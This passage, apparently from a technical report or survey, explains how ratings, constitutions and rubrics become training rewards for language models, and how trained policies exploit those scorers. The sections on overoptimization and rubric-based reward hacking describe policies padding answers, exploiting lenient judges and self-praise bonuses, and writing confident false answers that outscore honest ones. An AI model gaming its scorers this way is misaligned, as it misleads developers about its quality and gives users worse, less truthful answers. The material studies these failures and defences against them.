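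Raters can interpret words such as "appropriately" and "overstepping" differently. If an assistant merges duplicate customers in a spreadsheet without asking, one rater may find it proactive and another may think it has overstepped. Developers settle such cases in the guidelines for raters, often after rating has begun. During the collection of HelpSteer2, NVIDIA and its contractor Scale AI had to clarify how to rate helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear, and guidance of this kind can determine whether a model learns to ask or to guess.

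### Published behaviour documents and who gets a say

Some developers publish a document that sets out how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and said that researchers and raters would use it as a guideline when creating data for RLHF. It covers many decisions about how to interact with users, including when to ask a clarifying question, how to express uncertainty and how to avoid flattery. OpenAI also tests whether its models comply with it. Across OpenAI models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between scores on that test and scores on their own evaluation of beneficial traits, so models that do well on one seem to do well on the other.

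Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution. In the original 2022 method, a model criticised and revised its own responses according to written principles, and a judge then used the principles to choose between responses. The version Anthropic published in 2023 borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the Sparrow rules. The January 2026 version is much longer and gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Claude uses it to produce training conversations and to rank possible responses.

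These documents let outsiders compare what an assistant does with what its developer intended, but they don't show how strongly training rewards each part. Company staff write them, and the raters who apply the criteria are not a cross-section of users either. Sparrow's raters were all UK residents with English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree, and 81% were white. HelpSteer2's raters were all based in the United States. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the choice of values for advanced AI should draw on public deliberation and democratic input, which their own list did not use.

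In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals on an online platform called Polis. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers kept statements that both groups supported. They then merged similar statements, reworded them as principles and trained a small model on those principles.

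The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The model trained on it did as well as one trained on Anthropic's principles in tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias across nine categories. But requiring both groups to agree removes the most contested questions, and a broad principle like "balanced information" leaves smaller questions unanswered, such as how long an answer should be.

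### Five kinds of feedback

Rating each attribute separately gives the most detail per response, but it is expensive. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 people rated pairs of responses to the same prompt, one after the other, so that a clearly better response would get a clearly higher score. Three people rated each response, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, for an average of 3.41 raters per response. NVIDIA and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations, leaving 21,362 rated responses. NVIDIA also removed prompts that contained code or were in languages other than English, because its raters weren't qualified to judge them.

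Choosing between two responses is easier than scoring them, since raters don't have to agree on what a 3 means, but the choice doesn't show why they preferred one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, calls pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback compared with the demonstrations, corrections and comments that people use with one another. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested six types of feedback in ten reinforcement learning environments and found that the alternatives to comparison could also train good reward models. The feedback was simulated, though, so the experiment can't show how well people would provide it.

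Written critiques let raters explain their judgements. For example, a rater might write that a reply is accurate but should have asked which duplicates to merge. Scores on a fixed list of dimensions would not record this. Critiques take longer to write than scores take to assign, and a developer needs another model to turn the text into a training signal for the policy.

The best-known early example of AI-generated labels is UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023. GPT-4 rated four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its ratings. Wang and colleagues describe such labels as cheaper and faster than human ones, but point out that the companies behind the strongest models forbid using their output to develop competing models. Mistakes are also easy to miss in such a large dataset. The software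 company Argilla later noticed that some responses in UltraFeedback had the top overall score of 10 but a scathing critique.

The fifth kind is feedback that people give while using an assistant, through ratings, corrections and complaints. It costs the developer almost nothing and comes from real tasks, but very few users provide it.

All of these methods have trouble with behaviour that rarely occurs. Glaese and colleagues therefore gave raters one rule and asked them to make Sparrow break it. These raters were more likely to produce that violation than raters who were asked to look for harm in general, even though the second group could see the full list of harm rules. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people seldom thought of. However, at least 19 of the 566 conversations that probed for harm in general uncovered a kind of harm that no specific rule covered.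 In 2.3% of surveys after probing, and 6.2% after rating finished conversations, participants reported a worse effect on their well-being than from similar tasks without harmful language.

### How far raters agree

Raters seem to agree more when questions are specific. Glaese and colleagues had two people rate each conversation against Sparrow's rules and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule, but 0.37 on whether the same conversations broke a general rule against harmful statements. Agreement varied between rules and was low for subtle ones such as the ban on microaggressions.

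The narrower question also made the ratings more useful for training. A classifier that judged one rule at a time and was trained on half of the ratings distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones better than a general classifier trained on all of them (0.81 against 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5).

NVIDIA measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which can be written as

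κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters' scores) / (average squared gap if scores were paired at random)

Because the gaps are squared, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. The table shows κ for each attribute at the start of the HelpSteer2 project and in the finished dataset, along with the attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | κ at the start | κ in the finished data | Correlation with helpfulness |
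|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Coherence had the lowest κ of the attributes, partly because of how κ is calculated. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so even scores paired at random would have been close together. This tends to keep κ low even when raters mostly agree. κ and the spread of the scores together suggest that two raters typically differed by a little under one point on coherence, and by about as much on helpfulness. A low κ can therefore mean either that raters are confused or that the responses hardly differ.

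The improvement between the two columns has several causes. Clearer guidelines and the removal of careless raters presumably made the scores more accurate. But when a sample had five ratings, NVIDIA also kept only the three that agreed most, which would raise κ even if all five people had guessed. It then dropped about 10% of the samples because raters still differed too much on helpfulness. Reflection likewise had five people label each pair and averaged the three labels that agreed most.

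This is sensible for arithmetic mistakes, but it may remove the cases that matter for interaction decisions. Zhang and colleagues had traced much of the disagreement in HelpSteer2 and one other dataset to ambiguous requests and differences in taste. If two of five raters wanted the assistant to ask a question and three wanted it to guess, the average leaves out the two, and the finished data show a consensus for guessing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can come from individual preference, and they set their threshold to balance noise against lost data.

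### When one impression colours every score

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness scores correlated at 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer. The difference between a response's two scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points on the five-point scale. Reflection found the same pattern with its nine attributes. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain many scores, identified a single dominant "quality" factor that correlated at 0.95 with raters' overall preferences.

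Some of the overlap between helpfulness and correctness is real, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. NVIDIA's definition of correctness also includes covering all the relevant facts, which is much of what makes an answer useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness came to matter more for helpfulness once almost every response was coherent.

Raters may also let one overall impression of a response affect every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. A rough calculation with NVIDIA's figures suggests that this happened. If helpfulness and correctness were exactly the same quality, and a rater's errors on the two were unrelated, then with κ at 0.79, averages of three ratings would have a correlation of about 0.92. The actual correlation is slightly higher, so raters who were too generous on one attribute were probably too generous on the other.

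The overlap limits what separate scores can do. If any two of nine attributes have a correlation of 0.8, the average of all nine has a correlation of 0.91 with each attribute. A reward for tone alone would therefore rank most responses much as a reward for the average of all nine would. A developer who raised the weight on tone might believe that the assistant's tone was improving when most of the change was in the overall quality of its answers.

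Separate dimensions can still be useful when one factor dominates the ratings. In HelpSteer2, verbosity ratings were almost uncorrelated with helpfulness ratings, perhaps because rating verbosity means describing the response rather than approving of it. How much one factor dominates also depends on which responses people compare. If some come from weak models and some from strong ones, ratings on most attributes will be correlated. Responses sampled from a single policy, as in GRPO, are closer in quality, so their differences in tone or focus should stand out more.

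Reflection's data show why a developer might still keep the separate scores. When raters judged early, weak versions of Beam, coverage influenced their preferences most. As the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. Overall preferences alone would have shown which responses raters preferred, but not that their main complaint had changed from missing material to padding.

Scores on different dimensions are less correlated when each dimension has its own test. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations of honesty, safety and similar qualities, each with its own prompts and grading. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was only 0.11. This figure compares models rather than responses, so it can't be compared directly with NVIDIA's or Reflection's. Tests meant to measure the same quality don't always rank models similarly. Two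 tests of sycophancy did, but two tests of reward hacking did not.

Asking about one dimension at a time should weaken the halo effect for the same reason, but it multiplies the work. In their study of agreement, Glaese and colleagues limited each rater to five rules per conversation to avoid fatigue. At that rate, getting two independent judgments on all 23 rules takes at least ten raters per conversation.

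### What limits feedback from users

Ordinary users could in principle give feedback on dimensions that paid raters can't judge, such as whether a question was worth the interruption. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, only about 4% of which contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was vague, like "wrong" or a complaint about the flow.

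They interviewed 16 people to find out why, and identified four barriers. The assistant loses track of the goal, so users start again instead of correcting it. Checking its claims takes too much effort. Users can't put into words what is wrong, and the assistant doesn't ask questions that would help them do so. Finally, users give too little detail for a useful correction, and the assistant's own responses have too much or too little detail. Several of the less experienced participants didn't know they could give feedback.

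These barriers distort the data as well as reducing the amount collected. One participant described accepting a mediocre reply and fixing it by hand because this was quicker than more prompting. In a log, that conversation looks like a success. An assistant that should have asked a question may therefore receive no complaint, and the developer gets feedback mainly from people patient enough to complain.

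Sharma and colleagues then built an interface in which users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare versions, or have the model ask what they meant. Twenty people used it for one writing task and ordinary ChatGPT for another. With the new interface, 58% of their feedback referred to the goal of the task, up from 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% specified what to change, up from 66%. The average message grew from 242 to 585 characters. The feedback wasn't significantly clearer, and participants didn't rate their productivity or the finished text much higher. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. Better tools can improve users' feedback, but people who want to finish a task may not do the extra work for long.

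### Replacing human raters

The first argument for AI raters is that they are cheaper and faster than human raters. In 2023 Lee and colleagues at Google trained one summarisation model on human preferences and another on AI preferences. People preferred the first model's summaries to those of a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 73% of the time, and the second's 71% of the time. They showed no preference between the first two models. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

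Reflection's results support using AI raters for conversational quality too. The team tried many versions of an AI judge's prompt and kept the one that best matched human labels. With that prompt, the judge's verdicts agreed with the labels more closely than human raters agreed with one another. Its predicted win rate for Beam against GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, was 56.5%, compared with 56.3% from human raters.

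Agreement above the human level doesn't show that a judge has found anything the raters missed, because the label is an average of the three closest ratings, and a model can predict a group's average better than any one member does. A judge that matches the consensus also leaves out the view of the minority who wanted to be asked. A judge calibrated on one version of a policy may be wrong about the next, as the shift from coverage to focus shows.

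Sharma and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that synthetic feedback can't fully capture the context and cultural variety that people bring, and conclude that human feedback is irreplaceable. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves. The objection is strongest for dimensions such as tone or initiative, where the right answer depends on what a particular person wants, and weaker for checking whether a response kept to a word limit.

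At Reflection, the judge and a separate generative reward model handle the large volume of comparisons, while people label responses to 200–300 prompts every two weeks, always including responses from the newest versions of the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats these fresh labels as the main defence against a policy that learns to raise its scores without satisfying users. People have a less direct role in OpenAI's trait data. A language model wrote each conversation from descriptions of a trait and a setting, such as medicine or law, so much of the human judgment that ratings would otherwise supply comes from the wording of those descriptions.

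## Turning ratings and rubrics into scores, and how models exploit the scorers

HelpSteer2 contains ratings of 21,362 responses, but Reflection's system ran more than 80 million rollouts while training Beam. That is far more than people could rate, so a developer needs a model to score them. This scorer may be a reward model with one output per dimension, a generative reward model, or a judge that grades each response against a rubric. All of them make mistakes, and a policy that trains against a scorer for long enough tends to learn behaviour that the scorer wrongly rewards.

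### One output per dimension

ArmoRM, an early example from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), reads a prompt and a response and returns 19 scores. Its builders started from an ordinary reward model, based on the language model Llama-3 8B and trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Such a model condenses the prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, h, and its last layer turns that list into a single score. ArmoRM's last layer computes a separate score for each dimension k:

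s_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here w_k is a list of 4,096 weights and b_k is a constant. The training loss is the squared gap between the score and the rating y_k that the response received:

loss = (s_k − y_k)²

If a response has a verbosity rating of 3 and the model predicts 2.5, the loss for verbosity is 0.25. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the builders had only about 78,000 weights to fit and used ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

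The scores can only be as distinct as the ratings behind them. If raters gave helpfulness and correctness almost the same scores, as in HelpSteer2, the regression will learn almost the same weights for both. The frozen part also limits the scores, because it was trained to predict overall preference and may have kept little information about dimensions such as initiative.

ArmoRM also has a gate that sets how much each of the 19 scores counts towards an overall score. The gate depends on the prompt, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, ArmoRM with its gate achieved 89.0 overall, 96.9 on ordinary chat and 76.8 on harder chat comparisons. Developers can also use the 19 scores separately. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative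 Reward* (2025) trained policies on mixtures of two scores at a time, chosen from objectives such as honesty, verbosity and safety.

### An assessment before the verdict

A generative reward model receives the prompt, the response and a description of the qualities to look for, often with a second response for comparison. It writes an assessment that ends with a verdict, which the training code converts into a number.

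If a developer has good written assessments, they can use SFT to train the model to imitate them, with a loss of −log P for each token, where P is the probability the model gave that token. A developer who has only people's choices can use reinforcement learning, treating those choices as the correct answers. The model writes several assessments of the same pair, each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human choice and 0 if not, and GRPO makes the rewarded assessments more probable.

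Reflection's generative reward model compared each rollout with an anchor, a fixed answer to the same prompt from another model. It used the nine attributes from the company's human ratings to reach one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, and the verdict was converted to a reward between 0 and 1. The team had also tried scoring each response without a comparison, but the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the range. Using the model's probabilities for each verdict also failed, because even negligible differences earned almost the maximum reward.

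Models that compare two responses can favour one because of its position. Reflection therefore kept the order of policy and anchor the same for every rollout on a given prompt. Any preference for the first position then raises all the rewards in the group by a similar amount, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean reward.

### A rubric written for the prompt

A judge that applies a rubric is usually an existing language model with no additional training. It receives the prompt, the response and a list of criteria, and checks whether the response meets each one. Human judgment enters through the criteria, so it matters who writes them.

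For HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 clinical conversations, physicians wrote the criteria. Few developers could pay experts to do this for every training prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, with a reference answer to guide them. The writing model also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

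r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Pitfalls have positive wording, such as "avoids misinformation", so a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose the user with the customer list writes "clean up this spreadsheet", and the policy replies: "Done! All phone numbers now have the same format, and I merged 14 duplicate customers." A judge might grade the reply and the file like this:

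| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts all phone numbers in one format | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Tells the user which entries it changed | Important | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Keeps the reply under 50 words | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Avoids merging customers without asking | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | 0 |

The reward is 1.3 / 2.9, or 0.45. A short reply listing the changed entries and asking what to do about the duplicates would earn 1. The last criterion alone is worth 0.31, so whoever wrote it decided that this policy should ask.

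Alternatively, the developer can show the judge the whole rubric and have it give one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall this way. Fixed weights give the developer more control but are hard to tune.

### What rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared rubrics with a judge that simply scored each response from 1 to 10. The best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, in relative terms. A second experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench prompts held out for testing, separates some of the causes:

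| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

So giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped most. In the main experiment, one generic list of criteria for all prompts did worse than a separate rubric for each prompt. This is awkward for developers who want to score every conversation on the same few dimensions, because a criterion such as "is concise" gives the judge little guidance unless it specifies what counts as concise for that request.

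In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues had a model read responses of varying quality to each of 130,000 user requests and write a checklist of the ways they could fail. Each item is a yes/no question with a weight from 0 to 100. A judge scored every response on every item 25 times and took the average, and for items like "contains three commas" a short program also checked the text. The researchers then kept the 40% of response pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the better response without a separate reward model.

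Training with checklists improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks in the study. Its score on InFoBench, which measures how many of an instruction's requirements a response meets, rose from 78.1 to 84.1. Using the same judge without a checklist lowered the score to 76.1. Training on ArmoRM's preferences raised it to 83.5 but lowered results on IFEval, a stricter test of formatting instructions. Another reward model, Skywork, produced much better results than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation.

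*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed several models sample responses and had them write criteria, merged the lists, and then added stricter criteria based on what distinguished the best answers. Replacing the medical rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* with new ones for the same questions raised the trained policy's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. With the full set of about 110,000 prompts and an initial SFT stage, the 14-billion-parameter policy reached 69.3, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2. Rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote from a plain request, without the extra steps, produced a policy that scored 60.9, so much of the gain over the 2025 rubrics may come from a stronger model writing them.

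### Calibrating a scorer to people

A developer calibrates a scorer by having people label a sample of responses, measuring how often the scorer matches their labels, and changing the scorer's prompt or training until agreement on held-out labels stops improving. Reflection calibrated both its generative reward model and its separate evaluation judge to human labels, and repeated this as Beam changed.

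For rubrics, the usual measure is agreement on single criteria. Li and colleagues compared human and model grades on 940 criteria. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, and judges with 30 billion parameters or more reached 0.74 to 0.80. But large judges can still do poorly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with the majority vote of three leading models, which agreed with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. GPT-OSS-120B matched the vote on 92% of medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 83% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 62%.

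The direction of the errors also matters, because wrongly passing a criterion gives the policy undeserved points that it can learn to exploit, while wrongly failing one only weakens the training signal. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passed 37% of the criteria and wrongly failed 1%. Even 92% agreement leaves two or three wrong grades in a rubric of 30 criteria.

### Following a stated profile

Since users want different things, a developer might describe a user to the scorer and have it judge on that user's behalf. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 288 invented users, each with a set of values from the World Values Survey and preferences about verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Four language models and two reward models had to choose the response each user would prefer.

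The scorer that did best with the full profile (about 200 statements on values and four on style) chose correctly about 75% of the time, up from 42% with no profile. When the researchers supplied only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%. That figure is partly a result of selection, because they had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. The large drop with the full profile still shows that the scorers were poor at picking out the relevant preferences. Asking the judge to reason in writing first added 5–6 points for GPT-4.1-Mini when the profile included values, but did not improve accuracy for two of the other three judges.

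Without a profile, five of the six scorers also favoured verbose responses, and they generally scored formal, difficult language above warm, simple language. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more, all six chose style more often, by 33 percentage points on average. A developer who wants answers to suit particular users would probably do better to give the judge one or two relevant preferences per prompt instead of the whole profile.

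### Quality rises, then falls

A scorer that predicts human ratings well on ordinary responses may do badly on the responses that training produces. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic demonstration. Asking people to judge a policy at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, and then trained policies to score well on the proxies. The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

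Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), give the curve for the gold score as

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where its value is β · d*, and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the peak is 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79, at a distance of 4.5. Gao and colleagues found that one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as they grew, so larger reward models allowed more useful training.

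Rafailov and colleagues found the same curve for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. A KL penalty can in principle hold the policy near the peak, but a developer who sees only the proxy score doesn't know where the peak is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research had not worked out how much divergence a given set of preference data can support.

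Rubrics have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, grade the same answers to a separate test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In the scientific domain, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Strictness could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

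### Mistakes that a policy learns to use

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's apparent progress came from the judge's errors. At each checkpoint they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three reference models reject / weight of all newly passed criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of what the policy was newly getting credit for was wrong. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% across the two domains and showed no upward trend.

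The errors fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge marked a criterion with several parts as met when the response satisfied only some of them. In 35%, it gave credit for something that the response implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. In the spreadsheet example, a lenient judge might accept "I merged 14 duplicate customers" as telling the user which entries changed. The reward would then rise from 0.45 to 0.69, and training would do less to teach the policy to list those entries.

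A judge from the same family as the policy can give it especially high scores. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with a judge of the same size. That judge scored the trained policy 0.85, while the 32-billion-parameter model in the family scored it 0.63.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how such exploitation begins by adding 0.5 to a judge's normal score whenever a response has a particular feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit this bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. In five of the six settings, the share of responses with the feature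 then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The researchers suspect the policy didn't learn to exploit the bonus in the other two because it almost never produced the feature. This fits Reflection's equation for the spread of behaviours, in which a rare behaviour grows slowly even if the reward favours it.

Training with a bonus for self-praise also lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training with the normal judge raised it to 47.4.

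### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge would reward the wrong thing if the rubric were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with the stronger judge and rubrics from *RubricHub*, then had the three reference models compare its answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, the reference models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

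The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer could be tedious or subtly wrong. Longer answers with more claims met more of the criteria but also contained more errors. This evidence is correlational, and the verdicts without a rubric came from models, not people. But AI judges usually favour longer answers, so bias is an unlikely explanation for their preference for shorter ones here.

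Rubrics can also give honest answers low scores. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that the accompanying documents cannot answer. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but its documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet reasoned that no trials meant no effect, so its rubric gave full marks on one criterion for the answer 0.0%. The rubric also gave marks for expressing no doubt. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that nobody could derive the figure scored 36.

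Across 150 such tasks, an attacking model could write a false answer that scored at least as high as the honest one on 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers decided that an answer was false. On a harder set of 45 tasks, the rate for the same rubrics and answers went from 33% to 76% when the researchers changed only the model set-up that made this decision. On that set, the rate was zero for rubrics that followed a checked statement of what the documents supported.

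### More dimensions: fewer loopholes or more targets?

Adding dimensions could make exploitation harder, because each contributes less to the reward. If all criteria have equal weight, a trick that fools the judge on one of them gains a quarter of the reward when there are four criteria and a thirtieth when there are thirty. If the judge's errors on different criteria are unrelated, they also tend to average out.

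But the errors don't stay unrelated during training, which favours any behaviour that triggers many of them together. Before training began, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 10% of medical criteria, or three in a rubric of 30 and fewer than one in a rubric of four. Longer answers satisfy many presence criteria at once, so a policy may be able to exploit thirty of them just by writing more. General criteria that recur across prompts are a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary and so satisfies "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the content.

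The medical rubrics in *RubricHub* average more than 30 criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues' policies still exploited them. Adding a dimension therefore helps most when the trick that raises the other scores lowers the new one. Padding lowers a conciseness score, and unsupported claims lower an accuracy score, provided that the judge can detect errors. A second dimension that rewards thoroughness would only strengthen the incentive to write more.

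### Defences and their effects

The simplest defence is to use a stronger judge. Other methods change the rubric. Yang and colleagues randomly dropped 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was certain to be rewarded every time. They dropped the same criteria for every rollout on a prompt so that GRPO could still compare the rollouts.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs rubrics before training starts. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing France in Asia. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This process runs for up to seven rounds. The number of criteria barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric on one benchmark. Asking a model to name a rubric's weaknesses without writing a bad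 response gave much less improvement.

| Defence | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Loss of overall quality, medical, seven-point scale (lower is better) | 2.26 | 0.95 |
| Stronger judge (Li and colleagues) | HealthBench | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Dropping half the criteria at random (*Rubric Dropout*) | ResearchQA, late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Repairing the rubric (*RubricArmor*) | Accuracy at picking the better response | 70.1% | 77.1% |
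| Combining rubrics from several models (Li and colleagues) | HealthBench | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| Adding penalty criteria (Li and colleagues) | HealthBench | 66.2 | 63.2 |

None of these removes the problem. Quality on ResearchQA still fell 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods, but never led the next best by more than 1.6 points. The repair also depends on models to recognise defects, so a mistake they share would remain in the rubric.

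The last row of the table seems to contradict Mahmoud and colleagues, who attribute the decline in quality to missing penalties. Li and colleagues attribute their result to judges' poor accuracy on negative criteria. The choice of test may also matter. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated that 76% of HealthBench's weight rewards the presence of content, so its scores would reflect little of the benefit of penalizing padding.

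An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by taking the average or the lowest, so that a trick has to work on more than one of them. This requires training and running extra models. Yang and colleagues present dropout as a substitute that needs less compute, since each random selection of criteria acts as a slightly different scorer. An ensemble offers little protection if all its members favour long answers.

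Developers also add penalties for tricks they have already seen. Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that their policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added an item to every checklist that required a direct response without irrelevant material. Reflection subtracted a penalty for length and added two graders, one to flag padding and one to flag withheld answers. It gave their flags more weight if human labels had often confirmed them. It also had to make the judge in its abstention training stricter after the policy learned to exploit hedged wording. Such fixes address only known tricks, and they don't always work. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, quality still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

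A developer can limit the harm by stopping training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop without a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the policy saw only the prompt. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's requirements during training. Within each run, the measure tracked the reference models' scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 training steps of when those scores peaked. The weak training judge's score kept rising, so it never indicated when to stop.

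Both this measure and the reference models' scores depend on the rubric, so neither can be used to find what the rubric leaves out. People reading recent responses might notice these omissions, which is one reason Reflection collected new labels every two weeks. In its first attempt at training for conversation, the evaluation judge's scores peaked early and collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the final version, the scores rose throughout training. By then the team had also switched to stronger judges, chosen better anchors and penalised the known tricks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the human labels contributed.

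## Combining several scores into one training signal

GRPO compares rollouts by a single number, so a developer with separate scores for correctness, tone and initiative must either merge them into one reward or find a training method that keeps them separate. Developers usually start by adding the scores together.

### What the weights mean

A weighted sum gives each response the reward

R = w_1 · r_1 + w_2 · r_2 + … + w_K · r_K

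where r_k is the response's score on dimension k and w_k is that dimension's weight. The ratio of two weights works as an exchange rate. If correctness has a weight of 2 and tone a weight of 1, the policy gains as much from two extra points for tone as from one extra point for correctness.

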